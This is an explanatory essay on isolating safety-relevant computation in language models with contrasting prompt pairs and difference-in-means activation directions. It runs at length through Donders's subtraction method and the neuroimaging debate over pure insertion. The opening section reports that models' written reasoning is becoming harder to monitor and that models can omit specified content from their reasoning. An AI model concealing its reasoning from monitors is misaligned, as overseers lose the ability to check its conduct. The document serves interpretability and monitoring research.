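# Contrasting Near-Identical Prompts to Isolate Safety-Relevant Computation in Language Models

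## Prompt pairs and the differences they leave inside a language model

Contrasting near-identical prompts is a way to study what happens inside a language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. A researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the same model on both, and subtracts the numbers the model computes on one from those it computes on the other. Safety researchers interpret the difference as a sign of something they want to detect, such as deception, refusal, or recognition that a conversation is a test.

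A prompt pair is two prompts designed to differ in one property and match in everything else. An example is "Tell the truth. What is the capital of Australia?" and "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The question is the same, and the two instructions have the same number of words. A capable model will answer Canberra to the first and perhaps Sydney to the second. The property that is meant to differ is called the target property, which here is whether the prompt tells the model to lie.

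A lie about Australia's capital is easy to spot in the answer. The method matters when the text reveals less. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, but the written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded from tests of models before release that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested earlier could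 solve only those that would take the student about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, and mentions that a model's internal activations could also be examined.

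### Where the numbers come from

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the result at each position. Both steps add their output to the position's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. It has 1,600 numbers at each token position in GPT-2-XL, the 48-layer model that is the main one in Turner, Thiergart and colleagues' *Activation Addition*. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

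Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the two runs on the Australian pair are identical at the word "Tell" and first differ at the next word. Every later position can also differ, including all of the question, even though its wording is the same in both prompts.

Researchers usually read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Attention gives that position access to everything before it, and the model uses the final vector there to predict the answer's first token. This choice also helps with the subtraction, because an activation contains information about its own token as well as about the context (*Disentangling Steering Vectors*, 2026). If both prompts end in the same token, such as a question mark or the marker that opens the model's turn in a chat, the subtraction cancels the information about the token and leaves the difference in context. Full responses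 rarely line up word for word, so *Disentangling Steering Vectors* matches each activation with its nearest neighbour from the contrasting set before subtracting.

The choice of position affects what can be measured. At the end of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction to lie but has not yet started writing the lie.

An activation can contain information that the model's answer doesn't reveal. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave a model two similar puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. Their readout, which scores candidate phrases by how well they agree with an activation, picked out the idea of the youngest person in the consistent puzzle, but in the contradictory one it picked out a contradiction between the statements. This is a single illustrative case, but cases like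 it make people want internal measures.

### Taking the difference

A single pair leaves a difference full of accidents. The vector for the Australian question will reflect lying, if it reflects lying at all, together with whatever lying about Canberra in particular involves. So researchers repeat the contrast over many questions and average. If $x_i^{+}$ is the prompt with the target property in pair $i$, $x_i^{-}$ is its partner without it, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$, the difference-in-means direction over $n$ pairs is

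$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{-})$$

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that two questions produced these invented values:

| Question | Told to tell the truth | Told to lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |
| At what temperature does water boil? | (2, 5) | (7, 6) | (5, 1) |
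| Mean | (1.5, 3) | (5.5, 4) | (4, 1) |

The direction is (4, 1). Averaging the two differences gives the same result as subtracting the two means. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) work pair by pair in *AutoLexSteer* so they can inspect each difference for quality. The second number in the table depends mostly on the question, rising by 4 from the Australia question to the water question under either instruction. The subtraction removes this shift from the direction, as intended.

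Averaging shrinks whatever varies from pair to pair, but not a property that accompanies the instruction to lie every time, such as the word "lie" or its faint suggestion of wrongdoing. Such a property is a confound, and adding more pairs does not remove it.

### What researchers do with it

The simplest use of the direction is as a detector. Projection scores a new activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and adding the products. With the direction (4, 1), the two honest activations in the table score 5 and 13 and the two lying ones score 18 and 34, so a threshold of 17.5, halfway between the group averages, separates them. A new activation of (6, 3) scores 27, so the detector classifies it as lying.

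The alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations how to weight each number. A probe may find a different direction. In the table, the first number is 1 or 2 for honesty and 4 or 7 for lying, so a probe that ignored the second number would also classify all four cases correctly. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore not enough to determine which direction, if any, the model uses.

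Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three lying prompts score 30, 22 and 11, and two honest prompts score 14 and 9. The lying prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairings (the exception is 11 against 14), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it would stay the same if every score rose by 100 in a new setting, but the old threshold of 17.5 would then flag every prompt as a lie.

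Steering uses the same direction to change what the model does. A researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, and the later layers compute from the altered values. Adding (4, 1) to the honest Australian activation (1, 1) gives (5, 2), which scores 22 and counts as lying. Removing the direction means subtracting just enough of it to bring the score to zero, which changes the lying activation (7, 6) to (−1, 4). If the model's answers change in the expected way, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, which no detection score can establish, but this doesn't show how specific the effect is.

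The difference also helps researchers decide where to try activation patching, which replaces an activation from one prompt with its counterpart from the other and measures the effect on the output. Swapping activations that are identical in both runs, as at the word "Tell", cannot change the output, so layers and positions with large differences are the natural places to start. Even a large difference may not affect the output if nothing later in the model uses it, and patching tests whether it does.

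### From one pair to many

Arithmetic on vectors of this kind is older than the method. In 2013 researchers showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies, and by 2016 others had found a direction in image-generating models that corresponded to smiles. Turner and colleagues applied the idea to the activations of language models in 2023, using a single pair of prompts and no averaging. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the result by a chosen strength, and added it back while GPT-2-XL was completing some other text. In their most systematic test, the pair was the word "weddings" and a blank. The model continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times for each layer at which they tried the addition. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with roughly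 2% without steering. The effect is large, but a topic is an easy target because it shows up directly in the vocabulary. Turner and colleagues also reported that adding the activations of the positive prompt alone worked less well, which is why they subtracted a second prompt.

Within months, Nina Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs, using the model Llama 2. This is now the standard method, although Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, warn that people use "difference of means" for several different procedures. One alternative takes the main axis along which the paired differences vary instead of their mean. Another works on the outputs of individual attention components instead of the residual stream.

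Ong and colleagues' study shows how researchers now build pairs. They listed 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests, and wrote about 50 pairs for each. Both members of a pair use the same prompt and template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. For each behaviour, they recorded the residual stream at the final prompt token, averaged the differences between members, and scaled the result to length one. Steering along the resulting direction changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 behaviours on two of their models and for 47 on the third. This check matters because the subtraction always returns a vector, even if the model has nothing that corresponds to the behaviour's name. Their detectors also failed for some behaviours. Between 21 and 30 of the 67, depending on the model, did not reach an AUROC of at least 0.76 in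 at least five of six kinds of conversation.

Studies vary widely in how closely they match the two prompts in a pair. The pairs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) differ only in the final word, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, and the sentences in each pair have the same length, topic and syntactic structure. The match is looser in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which contrasts "Provide an accurate factual summary of this event" with "Make up plausible-sounding details about this event" to obtain a direction for truthfulness. The aim is close to that of the Australian pair, but summarising and inventing are different writing tasks, so the direction could equally reflect that difference.

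Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to do most of the matching. To find directions that push a text from one word toward a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank", they had it write 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, with some clues shared and some pointing to only one of the two. Four filters cut the 500 to about 130. One filter trains a probe to tell the two sides apart and discards material on which its AUROC falls below 0.70. This ensures that the sides differ inside the model, but not that they differ in meaning, because a probe that only counted clues would also pass. To guard against this, an earlier filter removes pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, but the researchers had to anticipate that length could be a problem.

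They write that a direction isolates a concept if the two sets of prompts differ only in that concept, but that in practice the sets often also differ in length, syntax, answer format or the framing of the task. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, while random directions changed almost nothing, so the spillover is not just the result of disturbing the model. The directions might be mixtures, because the pairs varied several properties together, or a direction might equally pick out one real component on which many behaviours depend. Counting side effects does not distinguish between these explanations.

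Even perfectly matched wording does not guarantee that the difference between two prompts isolates one component of the model's computation. A model told to lie about Australia's capital may retrieve Canberra as usual and then take the extra step of replacing it. Or the instruction may change how the model processes the question from the second word on. The difference measures the extra step only in the first case, and psychologists call the assumption that this case holds "pure insertion". Both cases produce a vector, which may work well for detection and steering in either.

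## Donders's subtraction method and the assumption of pure insertion

Pure insertion came into psychology with the measurement of reaction times. In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders wanted to know how long a thought takes. A person can respond to a touch on the skin by moving a hand in about a seventh of a second, and Donders counted twelve steps in that time, from the effect on the sense organ to the contraction of the muscle. Physiologists could estimate the time spent in the nerves, which put the mental part of the reaction below a tenth of a second but didn't show that it took any time at all. So Donders added a mental act to the task and measured how much longer the reaction took.

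In the first version of Donders's experiment, participants felt an electric shock to one foot and responded with the hand on the same side. They took about 66 milliseconds longer when they did not know in advance which foot would be shocked. Donders attributed the whole increase to recognising the side and choosing the hand, because he assumed the rest of the process was the same in both cases.

### Three tasks and two subtractions

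The shock experiment gave one figure for two mental acts. To separate them, Donders turned to vowels. Two people sat at the opening of a phonautograph, a device that traces sound as a line on a turning cylinder. One called out a vowel and the other repeated it as fast as possible, while a tuning fork marked the time on the same cylinder. There were three tasks, with these reaction times in milliseconds:

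| Task | What the listener had to do | Mean | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Repeat a vowel known in advance | 201 | 170.5 |
| b | Repeat whichever of five vowels came | 284 | 237.5 |
| c | Repeat one particular vowel and stay silent for the others | 237 | 212.6 |

In task c, a listener waiting for "i" can hold the mouth in position, as in task a, and only has to breathe out on recognising the sound. Donders therefore took c minus a, 36 ms, as the time needed to recognise the vowel. Task b requires both recognition and a choice among responses, so he took b minus c, 47 ms, as the time needed to choose. He repeated the subtractions with the fastest times, which he thought the purest because distraction lengthens a reaction, and got 42 and 25 ms. His final figures, 39 ms for recognising and about 36 ms for choosing, are the averages of the two sets of results.

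Choosing takes longer than recognising when the mean times are compared, but recognising takes longer when the fastest times are compared. The figures also come from only one person, Donders himself, in three series on one evening. Many others could not reliably stay silent when task c required it. Donders threw out any series in which someone made this mistake even once, because he could not be sure that the person had waited to recognise the vowel on the other trials.

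Researchers agree that having to choose between responses adds time, but they disagree about what the extra time measures. The University of Nottingham's *Psychological experiments*, a guide for a laboratory class, gives the usual increase as 75 to 200 ms for a choice between two responses.

### What pure insertion requires

Pure insertion is the assumption that a component can be added to a task without changing any of the components already there. Suppose the old task has $k$ steps, one after another, and step $i$ takes time $T_i$. The new task has the same steps, now taking $T_i'$, and an added step $X$. The difference in reaction time is

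$$RT_{\text{new}} - RT_{\text{old}} = T_X + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(T_i' - T_i\right)$$

Under pure insertion every $T_i'$ equals $T_i$, so the sum is zero and the difference is the duration of the added step. If the old steps change, the difference combines the duration of the added step with those changes. For example, the 36 ms for recognising a vowel could be a hypothetical 50 ms of recognition minus a hypothetical 14 ms that the listener saved on the other steps by concentrating harder, and any pair with the same difference would fit. Changes in the old steps can also cancel out, in which case the subtraction gives the right answer even though pure insertion is false.

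The equation also assumes that the steps follow one another without overlapping. Suppose recognition takes 60 ms, but the speaker starts preparing to breathe out during the last 24 ms. Adding recognition then lengthens the reaction by only 36 ms. Pure insertion holds because no other step has changed, but the subtraction underestimates how long recognition takes. Researchers have not settled how the steps combine. *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram* lists a minimal set of steps on which researchers seem to agree (taking in the stimulus, weighing the evidence and starting the response), but describes how these steps produce the reaction time as unclear.

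The experimenter must also correctly identify what each task requires. James McKeen Cattell criticised Donders on this point in *The Time Taken Up by Cerebral Operations* (1886). A person who must respond to one stimulus and ignore another has to recognise the stimulus and then decide whether to move, so task c adds a decision as well as a recognition. Cattell had two observers lift a hand when a white surface appeared and keep still when it did not. They took 61 and 95 ms longer than in a simple reaction. Since he saw no way to add the recognition without the decision, he divided the extra time equally between them. This was a guess, as he more or less admitted, and it gave recognition times of roughly 30 and 50 ms for the two observers.

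This complaint is about the list of steps, and would stand even if every old step stayed the same. Cattell made the assumption of pure insertion separately, "though not without hesitation", when he supposed that the processes shared with the simple reaction took the same time in both tasks. He could avoid the assumption by leaving the decision in place and varying only what the observer had to recognise. For example, recognising a colour took the two observers only 5 and 7 ms longer when there were ten possible colours than when there were two. The additive-factors method, which Saul Sternberg introduced in 1969, is also based on changing an existing step instead of adding one.

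### Does the rest of the task stay the same?

Donders knew the objection to pure insertion because he had raised a version of it against Hermann von Helmholtz. Helmholtz had estimated how fast human nerves carry signals by stimulating the skin at two distances from the brain and subtracting one reaction time from the other. Donders objected that this works only if the brain takes equally long to process both stimuli. Helmholtz and his colleague Baxt later avoided this problem by stimulating a motor nerve at two points on the arm and timing the twitch of the thumb muscles. Their method excluded the brain from the measurement, which Donders could not do because he was studying recognition and choice.

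In the 1890s the German psychologist Oswald Külpe generalized the objection. He and others in Wilhelm Wundt's circle asked people to describe what went through their minds during a reaction, and Külpe argued that a person given a new instruction performs a different task as a whole, not the old task with something added. On this view, no part of task c corresponds to task a. Such reports are weak evidence about events lasting 40 ms. The objection also doesn't establish how large the changes are, and a change of two milliseconds would have had little effect on Donders's estimates.

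The evidence that preparation matters was firmer. Ludwig Lange, in *New experiments on the process of the simple reaction to sensory impressions* (1888), took it as beyond doubt that people register a stimulus faster when they expect it more. The three vowel tasks differ in how much the listener can expect, since the listener knows what is coming in task a, waits for one vowel in task c, and has to be ready for five in task b.

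Donders encountered the effect when he replaced the spoken vowels with written ones. Recognising a letter and choosing the response (b minus a) took about 170 ms, twice as long as with sounds, but recognition alone (c minus a) took hardly longer than with sounds. He explained that in task c a person can prepare by keeping the one letter in mind and comparing whatever appears with it, whereas in task b this would slow the responses to the other four. The explanation is plausible, but it undermines his subtraction, because if recognition is slower in task b than in task c, b minus c includes that slowing as well as the choice. The spoken version has a similar problem, because the mouth is in position beforehand in task c but cannot be in task b.

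Andries Sanders recounts in *Reaction Processes* that psychologists realised only in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis. The hypothesis is hard to test because the subtraction in the equation above gives a single number, and we cannot tell from it which terms contributed.

One way to get more information is to use the whole spread of reaction times instead of the mean. Gregory Ashby, in *On the Role of Pure Insertion and Selective Influence in Reaction Time*, developed tests for the case in which the duration of the added step follows an exponential distribution, where short durations are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer at some rate $\lambda$. Let $f_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $f_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the curves showing how often each reaction time $t$ occurs in the two tasks. If the added step is also independent of the old ones, and these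 are unchanged, then

$$f_{\text{new}}'(t) = \lambda\left[f_{\text{old}}(t) - f_{\text{new}}(t)\right]$$

The left side is the slope of the new task's curve, which is zero at the curve's peak, so the two curves must cross there. An experimenter can check this without knowing $\lambda$. A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the added step may not be exponential.

Another way to test pure insertion is to examine the movement. Marcus Raichle, in *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* (1998), describes a standard criticism, that the time a person needs to press a key after deciding to press it depends on the kind of decision. Ulrich, Mattes and Miller (1999), in *Donders's assumption of pure insertion*, tested the assumption by examining the dynamics of the response, including its force. If task c adds only recognition to task a, people should press equally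 hard in both. A difference in force would count against pure insertion even if the reaction times added up, but equal force would support the assumption only for the last step.

Electrical recordings from the scalp can show earlier stages of the reaction. *An ERP study of cognitive architecture and the insertion of mental processes* (2011) compared a choice task like Donders's b with a go/no-go task, the modern name for c. The researchers recorded over the primary motor cortex, which controls movements, and the supplementary motor areas, which help to prepare them. A signal that appeared over the supplementary motor areas in the choice task was absent in the go/no-go task. This supports Donders's view that task b contains a process that task c lacks. Task c may still involve a decision, as Cattell argued, but it doesn't seem to be the same kind of decision as in task b.

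The result gives less support to pure insertion. According to the review *The Way We Do the Things We Do* (2018), the choice task also produced inhibition over the motor cortex on the same side as the responding hand, the side that controls the other hand. The go/no-go task produced none, presumably because there was no wrong hand to hold back. So the two tasks differ in at least two ways. If an experimenter sees the recordings and then defines "choosing" to include both differences, b minus c becomes the time for the two together, but the experimenter is no longer using the subtraction to find out what was added.

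### Subtracting pictures of the brain

Researchers revived the method for brain imaging in the 1980s. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to show where blood flow in the brain rises, which happens where nerve cells become more active. Raichle explains that a tracer that loses half its radioactivity in about two minutes let researchers scan the same person several times in one session, with a different task each time. They could then subtract one image from another, much as Donders had subtracted reaction times.

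The best-known early example is the experiment on single words by Petersen, Fox, Posner and colleagues (1988), in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*. They built up the task in layers. Participants first looked at a fixation mark. Next they saw or heard nouns without having to do anything. Then they said each noun aloud, and finally they said a verb that went with it, such as "eat" for "cake". Each layer served as the control for the one after it. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET* lists the areas to which the researchers assigned each kind of processing:

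| Subtraction | Processing it was meant to isolate | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing nouns, minus fixation | The visual or auditory form of a word | Left extrastriate cortex for seen words, left temporoparietal cortex for heard ones |
| Saying the noun, minus seeing or hearing it | Planning and producing speech | Left premotor cortex, left anterior insula and supplementary motor cortex for planning; rolandic cortex for the movement |
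| Saying a verb, minus saying the noun | Meaning and the selection of a response | Left ventral prefrontal cortex for meaning, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for generating the word, anterior cingulate for selection |

The last row has three labels but only one subtraction. The difference between the two pictures can show that three areas became more active, but not which of them deals with meaning and which with selection. According to the review, Petersen and colleagues used other deductions as well as the results to tell these apart.

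They did not have to assume that the areas work one after another, and their model had several parallel routes between the areas for perceiving, understanding and pronouncing words. Overlap in time can invalidate a subtraction of reaction times, but it is much less of a problem when the subtraction is used to locate brain activity. The method still depends just as much on pure insertion. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes it as the main assumption behind the early PET and MRI subtractions, in the slightly weaker form that, to a first approximation, separate mental processes do not influence one another.

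The verb task shows how strong the assumption of pure insertion is. A person who sees "cake" and answers "eat" says the verb instead of the noun, and must also suppress the more habitual response of reading the noun aloud. Both tasks involve seeing the noun and moving the mouth, but it is doubtful that the verb task contains the noun task plus a search for meaning.

Raichle, who worked on the word experiments, thought that imaging resolved the old dispute because a brain scanner would show whether the other steps had changed, which Donders could not see. Some areas that were active at one layer of the word task did become inactive as the task grew more complex. With practice on the verb task, other areas replaced those that had been active at first. Imaging has the advantage of detecting these failures of pure insertion, but detecting them doesn't make the subtraction valid. Karl Friston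 and colleagues had argued in 1996 that imaging researchers should give up the assumption altogether.

The failures are also easy to misread. A difference picture can show a decrease in an area's activity because the task suppressed it, or only because the control task had raised it. Raichle warned that even specialists confused the two. Telling them apart requires a third picture, taken with the person at rest.

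Some changes in processing would also fail to show up in the image. Nerve cells use energy both to excite and to inhibit one another, and Raichle accepted that blood flow measurements cannot distinguish the two. An area could therefore do quite different work in two tasks but draw the same amount of blood in both, and the subtraction would then remove it just as it removes an area whose work stayed the same.

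## Interactions, factorial designs and the case against subtraction

The additive-factors method, which Sternberg introduced in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), avoids the assumption of pure insertion. People do the same task throughout while the experimenter varies two of its features, called factors. The experimenter then checks whether changing both factors together changes reaction time by the sum of their separate effects. If it does, this is evidence that the factors act on different processing steps.

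In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they take longer if the word spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, discusses an experiment that also varied how strong or pale the ink was. Pale ink and conflicting words both slowed people down, and the two delays added. Sternberg's explanation is that people first discriminate the colour, which takes longer for pale ink, and then retrieve and say its name, which takes longer when the word conflicts. If $s$ is the strength of the ink and $w$ is whether the word conflicts, then

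$$RT(s, w) = T_{\text{colour}}(s) + T_{\text{name}}(w)$$

Changing $s$ affects only the first term, so pale ink should cause the same delay with either kind of word. The method does not assume pure insertion, but it also does not measure how long either step lasts, which is what Donders wanted to know.

The experimenter has to test pale ink with both kinds of word because a reaction time combines the contributions of all the steps. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, calls this a composite measure. A pure measure reflects only one process. His example of pure measures comes from rats that Seth Roberts trained to press a lever for food. When Roberts increased the time until food became available from 20 to 40 seconds, the rats' pressing peaked about 20 seconds later, but their peak rate barely changed. When he raised the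 share of trials with food from 20% to 80%, the peak rate rose by about 42 presses a minute, but the time of the peak shifted by only about a second. Roberts tested three of the four combinations, which was enough because each measure responded to only one factor.

Sternberg considers a factorial design essential for a composite measure, because the evidence lies in how the factors' effects combine. A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors. Friston and Price point out in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) that brain activity is also a composite measure.

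### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose a Stroop experiment gave these invented reaction times, in milliseconds:

| | Matching word | Conflicting word | Effect of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ink | 600 | 650 | 50 |
| Pale ink | 700 | 810 | 110 |
| Effect of pale ink | 100 | 160 | |

Each number in the last column is a simple effect, the effect of one factor at a single setting of the other. A conflicting word adds 50 ms when the ink is strong and 110 ms when it is pale. The main effect of conflict is the average of the two, 80 ms. The interaction is how much the effect of one factor changes with the setting of the other, here 110 − 50 = 60 ms. The bottom row gives the same answer, 160 − 100 = 60 ms. If the time for a conflicting word in pale ink had been 750 ms, both simple effects of conflict would have been 50 ms and the interaction would have been zero.

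Now suppose an experimenter uses only strong ink and subtracts 600 from 650. The 50 ms is a correct estimate of what conflict costs with strong ink. It is a mistake to report it as the cost of conflict in general, because this treats a simple effect as a main effect. If $M$ is the main effect and $I$ is the interaction, the two simple effects are

$$M - \frac{I}{2} = 80 - 30 = 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad M + \frac{I}{2} = 80 + 30 = 110$$

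A single subtraction therefore gives one equation with two unknowns. Testing more people with strong ink would make the 50 more precise but would not reveal the 60.

The main effect also needs careful interpretation because it is an average, and conflict did not add 80 ms with either kind of ink. The average depends on which inks the experimenter chose, and even paler ink might have raised it. If a factor adds 40 ms at one setting and subtracts 40 ms at the other, its main effect is zero even though it changes the response time at both.

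### The argument against cognitive subtraction

Imaging researchers call their version of Donders's method cognitive subtraction. The best-known attack on it is *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, by Friston, Price, Fletcher and colleagues (1996). Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers who attribute the difference between two tasks to an added component are usually assuming pure insertion.
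2. Pure insertion requires that the components of a task do not interact.
3. A factorial experiment can test for interactions.
4. When researchers run such an experiment, they find that components do interact in the brain.
5. So pure insertion is not valid for brain activity, and researchers should use designs that measure interactions instead of assuming them away.

Pure insertion could still hold in psychology despite the experimental result. People might recognise an object and retrieve its name in two separate steps, even though the brain activity for the two does not add up. Friston and colleagues do not rule this out, because their claim is about how the brain carries out cognitive processes. But subtracting brain images requires the activity to add up, so this possibility is little help to researchers who use that method.

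The step from the experiment to the conclusion is more open to question. A single interaction refutes pure insertion as a general rule, but it doesn't show how often or how badly the rule fails. Interactions may be small in most comparisons, but a researcher would need a factorial experiment to find out.

### Naming objects and naming colours

Friston and colleagues' experiment crossed object recognition with phonological retrieval (finding the sound of a word). Phillips's course slides, *Experimental Design*, describe a design of this kind. People see either an object or a coloured shape, and either name it or just say "yes", so every condition involves speech but only some require a name. *The neural regions sustaining object recognition and naming* (Price, Moore and Humphreys, 1996) used four similar conditions in a PET study. Participants saw coloured outline drawings of objects or coloured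 nonsense shapes, and either named the object or the shape's colour, or only viewed them.

The area of interest was the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain's temporal lobe. Friston and colleagues found that it became active when people recognised objects, and that retrieving the object's name strongly changed this activation. Yet retrieving a name did not activate the area by itself. These invented activity levels show the pattern:

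| | Nonsense shape | Object |
|---|---|---|
| View it and say "yes" | 50 | 54 |
| Name the colour or the object | 50 | 60 |

Recognising an object adds 4 during viewing and 10 during naming, so the interaction is 6. Naming adds nothing for a shape and 6 for an object.

A researcher who showed only shapes would conclude that the area has nothing to do with retrieving names. One who showed only objects would find a difference of 6 and might call it a naming area, although naming a colour leaves its activity unchanged. Building up the task in layers, as Petersen and colleagues did with words, does not solve the problem. The difference between viewing a shape and viewing an object is 4, and the difference between viewing the object and naming it is 6, so each step appears to add a separate component. This sequence omits naming the colour of a shape, and without that condition the researcher cannot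 tell that the 6 depends on there being an object.

Friston and colleagues concluded that the inferotemporal cortex helps to retrieve names when people name objects. The interaction supports this, but Phillips warns that retrieving a name may make object recognition more demanding. A person can say "yes" to a picture of a dog after a glance, but has to identify it as a dog before naming it. The area could then be doing more recognition without helping to retrieve the name, and the table would look the same.

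People may also silently name objects they are only asked to view. Imagine a different area whose activity rises from 50 to 55 whenever someone retrieves a name, whatever the picture. Its activity would be 50 when people view shapes and 55 in the other three conditions, because people would also retrieve names when viewing objects. Naming would appear to add 5 for shapes and nothing for objects. The result would be an interaction of −5 in an area where the components add, because the experimenter failed to control when people retrieve names.

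*Imaging neuroscience* (Friston, 1998) applies the critique to the label "word-form area", which researchers might give to an area of visual cortex that responds more to words than to strings of meaningless letter-like characters. The area might respond to any string of letters, and respond more strongly when other areas retrieve the sound of the string. Suppressing those other areas might then remove the difference in its response to words and other strings. Friston says that the area would still be necessary to the system that perceives words, but that the label would be too simple.

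He also points out that psychologists could treat the integration of sight and sound as a component of its own, and the interaction would then be that component's activity. This preserves the idea of separate components, but it means a researcher can always explain effects that don't add up by naming another component.

Giuseppe Sartori and Carlo Umiltà took the criticism further in 2000 and argued that comparing different tasks is logically untenable. Their objection rests on the distinction between changing a task and changing something within it. Friston and Price describe cognitive subtraction as a qualitative change to the task, meant to add a new component. In what Sternberg calls process decomposition, the experimenter keeps the task the same and changes the stimuli or the context. If two tasks differ in kind, they may share no components, as Külpe had argued, and the difference between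 them cannot show that they do.

By this standard, the naming experiment is only a partial improvement, because it changes the task from "say yes" to "name it" as well as changing the stimulus from an object to a shape. Naming a colour may also differ from naming an object in ways unrelated to recognising objects. Still, "logically untenable" seems too strong if it means that comparing tasks provides no evidence. The four conditions rule out the simplest account, in which recognition and naming each add a fixed amount of activity, but not several others.

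### The baseline problem

Even if components never interacted, subtraction would need a baseline task that involves everything except the process of interest. Such a task is hard to find, and Price, Moore and Friston (1997) treat this as a separate limitation in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*.

Phillips illustrates the difficulty with faces. A picture of the Queen leads people to recognise someone, so an obvious control is a picture of a similar woman whom they do not know. But a participant may wonder whether she is Aunt Jenny, which brings recognition into the control task. A picture of something very different from a face avoids this, but it differs from the picture of the Queen in many other ways. A third option is to show the same face in both conditions and ask for the person's name in one and gender in the other. The pictures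 are then identical, but the task may change how people process the face.

In *Cognitive conjunction*, Price and Friston (1997) proposed a method that depends less on finding a perfect baseline. A researcher uses at least two pairs of tasks, where the tasks within each pair differ in the process of interest, and looks for brain areas that become more active in every pair. The tasks within a pair may also differ in other respects, as long as the pairs do not share those other differences. To study name retrieval, for example, one pair could be naming and viewing objects, and the other naming and viewing colours. If the tasks in the object pair also differ in how carefully people examine an outline, this should not matter, because the colour pair doesn't require them to identify an outline.

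A conjunction is stricter than a main effect. In the invented inferotemporal data, naming adds 6 for objects and 0 for shapes, so its main effect is 3. That could be large enough to detect, but the conjunction should exclude the area because naming has no effect for shapes. An area where naming adds 5 in both pairs would pass the conjunction. Price, Moore and Friston recommend using a factorial design with both a conjunction, to find what the tasks have in common, and an interaction, to find what is specific to one of them.

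The statistical test has to match this logic. In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) stress that a conjunction means both task A and task B activate the area. Friston and colleagues had introduced a test in 1999 that compares the smallest effect with what chance would produce if none of the tasks had an effect. Rejecting that possibility shows only that at least one task has an effect. Showing that every task has one requires each effect to be significant on its own.

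Conjunction analysis also requires the researcher to know what the pairs share. Naming an object and naming a colour probably both take more effort than saying "yes". An area that responds to effort would then appear in both comparisons, and the conjunction would not exclude it. Adding pairs helps only if, in at least one of them, naming takes no more effort than the control task.

### When the control condition suppresses activity

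A baseline can also mislead by lowering activity. Kubit and Jack (2013), in *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, examined the right temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on the right side of the brain. In a common attention task, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. When the target occasionally appears elsewhere, people have to shift their attention, and activity near the junction rises. According to the leading theory, this rise was a signal that interrupts attention so that it can move.

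Kubit and Jack suggested that part of the rise occurs because a suppression ends. Concentrating on something non-social pushes activity in certain areas below its resting level. One of these areas is the angular gyrus, at the back of the junction, which they associate with thinking about other people. Suppose its activity is 50 at rest and 42 during focused attention. When the target appears in the wrong place, the person's focus breaks and activity returns to 50. Subtracting gives +8, the same result as if the area were helping to shift attention.

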